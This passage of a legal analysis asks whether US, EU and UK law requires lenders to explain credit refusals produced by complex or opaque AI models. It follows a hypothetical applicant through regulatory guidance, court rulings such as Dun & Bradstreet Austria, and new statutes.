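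A footnote limits this concession, since the agencies can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. Inaccurate refusal letters would violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act regardless of the guidance on the model behind them. It would be much harder to fault a bank that managed to send accurate letters without understanding its model.

The guidance covers only a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. The vendor's model that scored Ruiz would almost certainly qualify. A rule that automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy would not, because the agencies exclude fixed rules that are not based on such theories. Since a method must be complex to come under the guidance, complexity does not excuse a bank from oversight here.

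The agencies also excluded generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf, describing both as novel and rapidly evolving. A bank that used a chatbot-style model to read Ruiz's application and recommend a refusal would therefore find nothing in the guidance specific to that model. Orrick's lawyers advise banks to rely on their broader risk management for such tools. A contributor to American Banker complained in *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* that the agencies had left bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves.

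The agencies accept that a bank may be unable to validate a model bought from a vendor or obtain the information it asks for, and say only that the principles of model risk management "remain applicable". This is far more permissive than the United Arab Emirates' rule on vendor models. If Ruiz's bank asked its vendor how the model combined the 600 inputs and the vendor refused to say, the US guidance would not call for the bank to stop using the model, but the bank would still have to give Ruiz accurate reasons.

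The agencies also rescinded a 1997 OCC bulletin on credit scoring models. Its appendix covered compliance as well as financial soundness. The new guidance covers models in general, so it is a less direct source on what examiners look for in a credit model.

### The OCC's "super intelligence" framework

The OCC returned to generative and agentic AI on 4 November 2026, when it published a framework for its examiners with a short bulletin, number 2026-54 (OCC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026). In a footnote, the OCC (2026) defines "super intelligence" as the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities. The title is therefore misleading, because the framework is not about machines that outthink people. The OCC took the term from an executive order published in October. It used AI to help prepare the framework, and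 a human then reviewed, edited and approved it.

The framework covers credit decisions along with payments, fraud detection and customer service. The OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance already applies to other kinds of model. A conventional scoring model like the one used to refuse Ruiz would mainly fall under the April guidance, while the November framework would mainly cover an AI agent that collected her documents and decided her application.

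The OCC suggests that a bank's controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure increase, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that can move money might be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach is sensible for preventing losses, but it gives examiners no particular reason to worry about opacity, because an opaque model and a transparent one with the same powers and human oversight could end up in the same risk class.

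The framework lists explainability as one of the factors a bank could consider when it classifies a use of AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the others include how serious and reversible a decision is, its effect on customers, how sensitive the data are and how much the system does by itself. None of the framework's sixteen components is devoted to explainability. The "Reporting & Transparency" component mostly covers what a bank's staff report internally, though it also mentions that laws may require various notifications.

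The OCC comes closest to the rule that complexity is no excuse in its component on compliance. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, AI does not change a bank's underlying legal obligations, but its complexity and opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach. The OCC thus recognises the problem that the CFPB's circular addressed and leaves the duty in place, but it does not adopt the circular's conclusion that the duty rules out some models.

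The framework also does not require banks to do anything new. It sets no supervisory expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably still read it closely. They usually follow such guidance closely even though it does not bind them, according to Schroeder's Reuters report, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026). The advocacy group Better Markets has criticised the framework for ignoring fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reported.

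### What examiners are asking banks

By June 2026, OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking banks to map out their use of AI in higher-risk areas, including lending, according to Reuters, as cited in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026). The examiners asked about vendors, data protection and human oversight, and relied on existing rules, including consumer protection law. Sources told Reuters that AI now came up in every bank examination.

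Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises mortgage companies, told Sexton that a refusal notice must contain a reason and that lenders "can't just say 'The AI said so.'" He said they should therefore ask vendors how their products produce a result.

Officials have acknowledged that explaining AI is difficult. The OCC's spring 2026 report on risks to banks listed "lack of explainability" among the challenges of more advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, was more optimistic about AI's potential to extend credit to people with little or no credit history. But in *Responsible innovation and financial inclusion* (2026), she also said that using AI in ways that directly affect credit decisions poses greater legal compliance challenges than other uses. She did not say how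 banks should meet them. In April the three agencies announced plans to ask the public about model risk and banks' use of AI, which could eventually lead to more specific guidance.

Another change may make examiners less likely to press banks to explain their models. The OCC and the FDIC have adopted standards that direct supervisory warnings towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Examiners may therefore treat a bank's inability to explain its model as a documentation problem until the model starts losing money. Vague refusal letters could harm thousands of applicants while costing a large bank very little.

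Barr, who remains a Federal Reserve governor, drew attention to credit refusals again in November 2026. He warned that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The applicant's rights also depend on where the lender got such records. If a consumer reporting agency supplied Ruiz's rent history and it contributed to her refusal, the lender would have to name the agency. If the lender got the history directly from her landlord, the FCRA would entitle her only to learn the nature of the information, and she would have to ask in writing within 60 days.

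### What the states add

Colorado, California and New York have each addressed automated decisions, but they protect different people.

| | Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | California's privacy rules | New York's insurance guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decisions covered** | Lending, jobs, housing, insurance, health care and other important services | Lending, jobs, housing, education and health care, where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | Insurance underwriting and pricing |
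| **What the person can learn** | The principal reasons, how far the AI contributed, and the type and source of the data | On request, how the technology processed her data and how the firm used the result | The specific reasons for an unfavourable decision and the information behind it |
| **Main limit** | Banks can be exempt if comparable supervisory rules apply to them | Exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws cover | A regulator's reading of existing insurance law |
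| **Timing** | Originally February 2026, then postponed to 30 June 2026 | In force since January 2026, with until 1 January 2027 to comply on automated decisions | Issued in July 2024 |

Colorado's legislators set out to require the fullest explanation. Ruiz would have learned that missed payments counted against her, how the AI had contributed to the decision and where the data came from. She could then have corrected the data and appealed, and a human would have reviewed the appeal where technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the Act, so Ruiz could not have sued under it herself.

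Colorado's legislature postponed the Act in August 2025 to give itself time to revise it, so firms that make decisions about people in Colorado should check the current statute before relying on the 2024 text.

The 2024 Act's exemption for banks is also hard to reconcile with federal policy. A bank could qualify only if its supervisors' published guidance or regulations imposed requirements substantially equivalent to the state's. The 2026 federal guidance would be unlikely to meet that condition, because it explicitly imposes no requirements.

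Rules from California's privacy agency require a firm that uses automated technology for a significant decision to tell people in advance and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Afterwards, people can ask how the technology processed their data to produce its output, though the firm may withhold trade secrets. A rejected tenant or job applicant could learn a good deal this way, but Ruiz might learn very little, because the state's privacy statute does not apply to most of the personal data that a lender collects under federal financial privacy law. She would still have her federal right to the principal reasons.

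California's civil rights regulator has had separate rules on automated tools in employment in force since October 2025. They apply discrimination law to these tools and require employers to keep records for four years, but do not give candidates a general right to be told why they were rejected.

New York's Department of Financial Services has been the most direct about vendors. In 2019 it told life insurers that they could not use a vendor's trade secrets to justify vague reasons for an unfavourable decision. In broader guidance issued in July 2024, it also said it expects insurers to show a rational relationship between the variables they use and the risk they insure. Regulation B's notice rules contain no comparable requirement. For loans, New York relies on an older and simpler provision in its human rights law, which requires creditors to give rejected applicants specific reasons on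 request and makes no exception for complex models.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The states' rules have also met opposition in Washington. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order in which he criticised Colorado's Act and directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. That argument would apply poorly to a duty to give reasons, since a lender can explain an output without altering it.

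An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to override one. A lender that wants to resist a state's notice rules may have a better argument under the FCRA, which already bars states from adding requirements on some of the subjects its adverse action notices cover. That argument would be strongest against state rules on what a firm must tell people about the credit reports it used, and weaker against a duty to explain the firm's own model, which the FCRA notice does not cover.

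## What does European Union law require?

In the EU, a lender whose automated system refuses an applicant must explain the refusal if asked, however complex the model is. The Court of Justice confirmed this in February 2025, after years of argument over whether the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contained a right to an explanation. The Court said much less about how to check whether an explanation is true. Two newer laws, one on consumer credit and one on AI, extend the right to decisions in which a human takes part. Member states were due to apply the consumer credit law from 20 November 2026, but the EU has postponed most of the AI law's requirements for credit scoring until December 2027.

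### The GDPR's rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain the law's aims but cannot create duties by themselves. The Article 29 Working Party read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so a firm needs an exception to make such a decision even if nobody objects.

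The law makes three exceptions. A firm may automate the decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let Ruiz ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a firm that makes such decisions to tell people so around the time it obtains their data, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 15 entitles them to the same information on request. Ruiz could therefore ask for it after the refusal, and the lender would normally have a month to reply. US law requires the lender to give or offer reasons in the refusal itself, but the GDPR does not.

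These rights are strongest when no human takes part in the decision. The Working Party contrasted two online loan applications. In one, a person decides with the help of an automated profile. In the other, an algorithm decides and the applicant receives the result "without any prior and meaningful assessment by a human". Only the second falls under Article 22. The article would still apply if an employee confirmed every refusal with a click, but not if the employee properly reviewed Ruiz's file. The lender might then not have to give her an account of the logic, although Article 15 requires one "at least" for fully automated decisions, which leaves room for a wider duty.

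### The dispute over a right to explanation

No article of the GDPR uses the words "right to explanation". Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the regulation would in effect create such a right, but Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that it would not.

The first argument against a binding right to an explanation came from the drafting of the General Data Protection Regulation. Recital 71 lists several safeguards for people subject to automated decisions, including an explanation of the decision. Article 22 repeats the others but leaves out the explanation. The European Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in the binding text, so the omission looked deliberate.

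Wachter and her co-authors also pointed to the timing. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a firm obtains the data, before it has decided anything, so it can only describe how its system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and they thought the words should mean the same thing there. On this view, Ruiz could learn that the lender scores applicants on their payment history and address, but not why it refused her.

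Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it. Ruiz needs it to exercise her other rights, above all the right to contest the decision. A general description of the model would not tell her whether she had anything to contest. She can also make a request under Article 15 after the decision, when there is a specific result to explain.

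The underlying disagreement was about how much weight to give the law's purpose when its text and history supported the opposite reading. Wachter and her co-authors gave the better account of how the legislators arrived at the wording. But EU judges consider a law's aims as well as its wording when they interpret it, which favoured Wachter's opponents.

### The Working Party's footnote

The Working Party took a position between the two camps in the guidelines it revised in February 2018. It acknowledged that machine learning can make automated decisions hard to understand, but expected firms to find simple ways to tell people the rationale or criteria behind a decision. The phrase "complexity is no excuse" comes from footnote 40, which is attached to this passage.

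The rest of the footnote relies on recital 58, which concerns situations, such as online advertising, where the number of companies involved and the complexity of their technology make it hard for people to know who is collecting their data and why. The Working Party applied this principle about complex data flows to models that are hard to interpret. The principle fits both because people need more help from the firm when they can work out less for themselves.

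The footnote requires only "information". A firm that only partly understands its model can still provide much of this, such as the criteria it used and the source of its data. However, the guidelines go further in an example about credit scoring, where a lender that relies on a score must be able to explain it and the reasoning behind it, even if a credit agency supplied the score.

The guidelines are not binding, but the European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party in May 2018, endorsed them. The Court of Justice later relied on the page that contains the footnote.

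### When a credit score counts as the decision

Many lenders buy scores from credit agencies. This used to leave applicants with nobody to explain a decision, because the agency could say that it had not decided anything and the lender could say that it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice decided a case involving SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about it, the agency gave her her score and outlined how it calculated scores in general. It withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

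The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case said a poor score led to a refusal in almost every instance, so the score itself seriously affected the applicant. The Court also wanted to prevent firms from escaping the rules by dividing the work between them.

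Because the lender refuses everyone above 7 per cent, this ruling would cover Ruiz's vendor if the vendor calculated the 9 per cent itself and sold the figure to the lender. It would not cover a vendor that only sold the software and never handled her data. The lender would then produce both the score and the refusal, and would have to explain both.

The Court did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the agency counts as having made a decision. If a lender treats the score as one factor among several and often lends to people with poor scores, the agency probably has not made a decision. The applicant would then have a weaker claim against the agency, and perhaps against the lender too if an employee had reviewed her application.

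### The €10 phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU next had to decide what an explanation should contain. A mobile phone operator had refused to give or extend a €10-a-month contract to an Austrian customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she could not afford it.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency appealed, claiming that trade secrecy exempted it from saying more. It had already told CK her score and said that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic facts about her. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this information was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score.

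CK had won, but the agency gave her no further information. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already met its obligations. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which noticed that the score the agency had shown her did not match the decision. The score indicated very good credit standing, but the operator had refused her because the agency considered her a poor risk for €10 a month.

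The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the agency should disclose. The expert's list is a useful benchmark because it describes roughly what someone would need to recalculate a score.

| What the expert wanted CK to receive | What Ruiz might receive | Position after the Court's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor | Two missed payments and the date of her move | She must be able to understand which of her data the firm used |
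| The mathematical formula | The model's parameters | A complex formula alone is not an explanation |
| The value assigned to her for each factor | Points lost for the missed payments, if the model works that way | The Court did not say that she must receive it |
| The ranges within which different data receive the same value | For example, that any stay under six months counts equally | The Court did not say that she must receive them |
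| A list of scores from six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule | Scores of other applicants | If the firm claims that the list is protected, it must give it to the authority or court, which decides what she may see |

The expert assumed that each factor had its own value, as on a scorecard. In a model where the inputs interact, like the one that scored Ruiz, the third and fourth items on the list may not exist. A rule based on the list would therefore have suited simple models but left firms with complex ones unable to comply.

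### What the Court required

The Vienna court sent its questions to the Court of Justice in February 2022. That court paused the case until it had decided *SCHUFA*, and answered on 27 February 2025.

The CJEU started with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents vary in meaning across the GDPR's official languages. The Dutch version refers to useful information and the Romanian to relevant information, while the English and German words can suggest that the information should be both intelligible and valuable. The court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them. It then considered the purpose of the right and found that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

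The Court concluded in paragraph 57 that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of the result it produced. This ended the dispute over whether the right existed. Wachter and her co-authors were correct that a recital could not create it, but the Court found the right in Article 15 itself and used recital 71 only as evidence of the article's purpose.

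Under paragraphs 58 to 61, the firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither an algorithm nor an account of every step is sufficient. The person must be able to understand which of her data the firm used. The complexity of the operations does not relieve the firm of its duty to explain.

In some ways this is stricter than Regulation B, which requires a US lender only to name the principal factors. An EU lender has to say something about how it used them. But the Court did not require firms to rank the factors. A lender that listed all 600 facts about Ruiz would fail the conciseness requirement, yet the Court gave no rule for choosing which ones to mention.

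Under paragraph 62 of the judgment, a national court in a profiling case could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations of this kind in 2017, although the judgment does not mention their paper. A counterfactual about the missed payments would show Ruiz the mistake at once.

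This paragraph probably matters more to lenders than the one on complexity. A firm can rerun its model with altered data and report what happens without understanding the model's inner workings. If national courts accept such answers, many black-box models can meet the standard. But the Court said only that a national court "could" accept one, and it did not say which of several possible changes a firm should report. Ruiz might also have been approved if she had moved house three years earlier, but telling her so would not help her find the error.

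### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on an Austrian law under which people generally had no right of access to their data if granting it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A member state cannot decide the outcome of conflicts between secrecy and access in advance, because the interests must be weighed in each case.

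The firm cannot weigh the competing interests itself, so it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The same applies if an explanation would reveal another person's data. Staff of data protection authorities have a duty of professional secrecy, and EU trade secrets law allows courts to restrict access to documents and hearings.

The ruling strengthens Ruiz's position considerably, but the procedure may be slow. CK was still waiting for an explanation more than five years after the federal court ruled in her favour. The procedure also depends on the firm having the secret information. If Ruiz's lender never obtained the model's design from the vendor, the lender cannot hand it over, and the authority would have to find another way to get it.

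### Who checks that the explanation is true

In CK's case, the Vienna court had worried that a firm could give a false explanation without anyone knowing. It asked whether information counts as meaningful only if the person can use it to check whether the explanation is accurate. It thought the right to such information would be useless without some guarantee of this kind.

The CJEU combined this question with two others and did not answer it directly. It replied that a firm must explain the procedure "actually applied". A false explanation therefore breaches the GDPR, but the ruling does not give the recipient a way to detect one.

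Ruiz can check some things herself. The right of access covers the data as well as the logic, so she could obtain her file and find the other woman's missed payments. She could also notice an explanation that contradicted the outcome. The Court told Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had arrived at the profile that led to CK's refusal, if that profile differed from the favourable one it had shown her. But neither check would expose a false explanation that was consistent with both the file and the refusal. If the lender blamed only Ruiz's recent move, for example, she might never look at the payment record.

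A data protection authority is better placed, because it can demand any information it needs from the firm. It could test a counterfactual by having the lender rerun the model without the missed payments to see whether the estimate fell below 7 per cent. It could also compare Ruiz's score with those of similar applicants, as the Vienna expert proposed. The judgment requires neither check, and an authority with thousands of complaints is unlikely to do them routinely.

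The GDPR's accountability principle may help, since it requires a firm to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation. A lender should therefore hold evidence that its explanations are accurate. The Court did not say this explicitly, and its judgment has no equivalent of the CFPB's withdrawn statement that lenders must validate post-hoc explanations.

The Court also did not decide how close an approximation must be, so national courts will have to. A strict reader could argue that a simplified substitute for the model never describes the procedure "actually applied", because the firm did not apply the substitute. But the Court was open to counterfactuals, which suggests a more tolerant standard that lets a firm describe how the result would change if the data were different.

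They may also have to deal with a firm that cannot produce any true explanation. The Court did not say that such a firm must stop using its model. But data protection authorities can prohibit unlawful processing, so even under the lenient rule, a firm could have to stop using its model in a particular case.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) is more directly relevant to Ruiz's loan. It covers most non-mortgage consumer credit up to €100,000. Article 18 gives applicants a right to an explanation whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. A lender that avoids Article 22 of the GDPR by having staff properly review each case can therefore still owe the applicant an explanation.

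The explanation is part of a right to human intervention. Ruiz could request a clear and comprehensible account of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She could also give her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the refusal. The lender would have to tell her that the assessment was automated and how to contest it. This fills a gap in the GDPR, under which she has to know to ask.

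Because the directive repeats the GDPR's language about "logic", courts will probably interpret it in line with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The directive does not specify how a lender should identify the reasons behind a black-box model's output, or how anyone should verify them. It does prohibit lenders from basing the assessment on data from social networks or on specially protected data, such as health records, which leaves less for them to explain.

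The directive required member states to adopt national rules by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. Because a directive takes effect mainly through national law, Ruiz generally could not rely on it against a private lender if a country was late. She would still have her rights under the GDPR.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Its rules on explanations are in Article 13, which covers what the vendor must tell the lender, and Article 86, which covers what the lender must tell the applicant.

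Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for deployers, the firms that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe any features that help to explain the output. This addresses a weakness in the GDPR, which requires the lender to explain its decisions but gives it no general right to information from a company that merely sold it software. If Ruiz's vendor refused to tell the lender how the model combined its inputs, Article 13 would give the lender a much stronger argument than it has now.

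Article 86 of the AI Act entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, so the person could still claim an explanation if an employee was involved.

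The right in Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide it. Once the Consumer Credit Directive is in force, the article should therefore add fairly little for people refused a loan. It would matter more to a job applicant whom an employer rejected after an AI system ranked her application, because neither the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions nor the credit directive would clearly cover her.

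| | GDPR, Article 15 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decisions covered** | At least those that are fully automated and have serious effects | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | Serious decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk systems |
| **Who must explain** | The firm that decides, or a credit agency if the lender draws strongly on its score | The lender | The deployer |
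| **Subject of the explanation** | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | The assessment, its logic and risks, and their effect on the decision | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| **Position in December 2026** | In force | Depends on national law, due to apply since 20 November | Disputable for credit scoring until at least December 2027 |

### The postponement of the AI Act's rules

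The EU changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify its digital laws. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply. The legislators said they made the change because the technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the bodies that would assess compliance.

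The requirements for systems listed in Annex III of the Act now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The delay covers credit scoring, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes. Article 13 is one of the postponed provisions, so Ruiz's lender cannot yet use it to get information from the vendor.

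Whether Article 86 already applies is less clear. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, which keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since that date.

But the postponed sections include the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that it does not yet have a high-risk system to explain. The transitional rules support the lender. If a system was already in use before the high-risk requirements start to apply, the Act will apply to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. This rule covers every credit model in use in December 2026. The lender seems to have the better argument, and Ruiz would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

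The same rule could delay the Act's effect well beyond 2027. A private lender may remain outside the requirements for as long as it uses its old model without significantly changing the design, whereas public authorities must comply by August 2030. Private lenders with the most opaque models therefore have a reason not to redesign them, although the GDPR still applies to every decision those models make.

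A legal opinion on the website of Austria's social ministry discusses how individuals could enforce the right in Article 86 and whether they could claim damages, including under the GDPR.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The other part of the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR, but the EU has not adopted it. It would keep the right to an explanation that the Court recognised, but change two rules that affect how people use that right.

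The first concerns when a firm may automate a decision. The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, as a list of conditions under which such decisions are allowed. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, welcomed an early compromise among member states because it appeared to drop this change. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, refers to the right in its existing form but keeps one of the Commission's clarifications, that a firm could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could also have made it.

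That would make it easier for Ruiz's lender to justify refusing people without human review, but the safeguards attached to automated decisions, including the right to an explanation, would still apply. If lenders responded by removing employees from the process, more people could become entitled to an explanation under the GDPR.

The second change could be a greater obstacle. A person obtains an explanation by making an access request, and firms can already reject requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. Under the May draft, a request would also count as excessive if the firm could show an abusive intention, for example that the person hoped to provoke a refusal and then demand compensation. The Council draft also mentions requests intended to adversely affect a judicial procedure. This should not cover someone who seeks an explanation in order to challenge a decision, since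 she is using the right for the purpose the Court identified. But a lender facing a lawsuit might argue that it does, and the wording would give that argument some support.

Another proposal would exempt firms from having to give people some information in advance when the relationship is simple, such as between a craftsman and a client. The exemption would cover only low-risk processing of small amounts of data, so it would be of little use to a lender that scores applicants on hundreds of facts.

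Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Public debate has mostly concerned other parts of the package. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* highlights the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies. The European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. The two institutions can negotiate a final text only after that, so in December 2026 Articles 15 and 22 still apply as the Court interpreted them.

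## What do UK authorities require?

A UK lender that refuses someone credit by fully automated means must give them information about the decision without being asked. This duty took effect on 5 February 2026. The ICO reads it as requiring a real explanation, which the lender cannot give unless it knows what influenced the result. But the ICO has published that reading only as a draft. The financial regulators have no specific rule on reasons for refusing credit and rely instead on broad duties to treat customers well and manage models properly.

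### The replacement of Article 22

After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own version of the GDPR, including Article 22, which allowed fully automated decisions only under three exceptions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Firms may now generally make such decisions if they offer safeguards. The ICO calls this a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

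Two restrictions remain. To automate a decision using specially protected data, such as health records, a firm needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. Firms also cannot automate a decision on the basis of a "recognised legitimate interest", a new category of pre-approved public-interest purposes. Neither restriction would affect Ruiz's lender if its model used only ordinary financial and address data.

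Article 22C requires the lender to give Ruiz information about the decision and to let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old Article 22 listed only the last three of these safeguards.

However, "information about decisions" does not necessarily mean the reasons for them. A lender could argue that it had complied by telling Ruiz that a computer had refused her. Ministers could settle this by making regulations under Article 22D, which lets them add safeguards, specify what the existing ones require, or declare that particular measures do not satisfy them. Parliament would have to approve the regulations.

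Ruiz also keeps an older right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Schedule 6 to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* preserves the duty to provide it, including when a person requests her data, and allows fines for breaches of the new articles. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the same words as giving a right to an explanation. JD Supra notes that UK courts may take that judgment into account but need not follow it, because the Court gave it after Brexit.

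The regulations that brought the new rules into force, *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026), apply them only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026. If the lender had refused Ruiz a day earlier, the old Article 22 would still govern her case.

### The ICO's draft guidance

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May (ICO consultation page, 2026). The final version will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The previous guidance stays available until then. In mid-November the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

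The ICO's draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) rejects the narrow reading of Article 22C. It says a firm must explain the actual outcome for the person concerned, and cannot just repeat its privacy notice. A loan applicant might need to know what data the lender processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The lender should also say whether another organisation's data influenced the decision. Ruiz would then learn about the missed payments and that the data came from a credit bureau, so she could trace the error.

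The firm must also understand the rules behind its automated decisions, or the factors that influenced them, well enough to explain them. In the ICO's view, a lender that could identify neither would break the law each time its system refused someone. The CFPB took a similar position in Circular 2022-03. But lenders can meet the ICO's requirement with many opaque models, because understanding the factors is enough, and a lender may know which factors mattered without knowing how the model combined them.

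The ICO is less demanding about proof. It says firms "must" provide a concise rationale, but only that they "should" be able to verify their results and use a system that records the key decision points. In ICO guidance, "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" marks what the regulator expects unless a firm has a good reason to do otherwise. The draft sets no standard for how closely a post-hoc explanation has to match the model.

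The ICO says in *What rights do people have?* (2026) that firms should avoid overly technical accounts of algorithms or code, because these make decisions harder to understand.

Putting an employee in the process does not necessarily take a lender's decision outside Article 22C. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the employee should review each decision before it takes effect, have the authority to change it, and have enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations. Spot checks do not count. The Act itself requires firms to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, which the ICO says is often too complex for a reviewer to explain or challenge fully. A decision based on an opaque model is therefore more likely to be "solely automated", and so to trigger the duty to explain, even with a person nominally in charge.

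The regulator asks for less in its advice on recruitment. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* says employers should tell candidates how they use a tool to make decisions, how accurate the tool is and what safeguards exist. Employers can give this information without making it complex or helping candidates to game the system. None of the three items would explain to a candidate why she was rejected, although Article 22C applies to her as much as to Ruiz.

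The ICO has begun to apply the same reasoning to AI agents. In October 2026, ICO official Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

### The 2020 conditions for black-box models

In May 2020 the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published *Explaining decisions made with AI*, the UK's most detailed official advice on opaque models. It encouraged organisations to consider interpretable models first, particularly for decisions with serious effects on people, but did not forbid black boxes.

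UK authorities set conditions for using black-box models. An organisation should first consider the potential impacts and risks thoroughly, and conclude that the use is suitable and that it has the capacity to build and run the system responsibly. It should also add interpretability tools that explain the system well enough for the setting, so that it can give people meaningful information about the rationale for any particular outcome.

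Under those conditions, Ruiz's lender could use its vendor's model if it had compared it with simpler ones, judged the risks acceptable and found a tool that identified the missed payments. It could not just assert that the black box was more accurate. But the lender would itself decide whether it had met nearly all of the conditions, and the guidance does not define how good the tools have to be.

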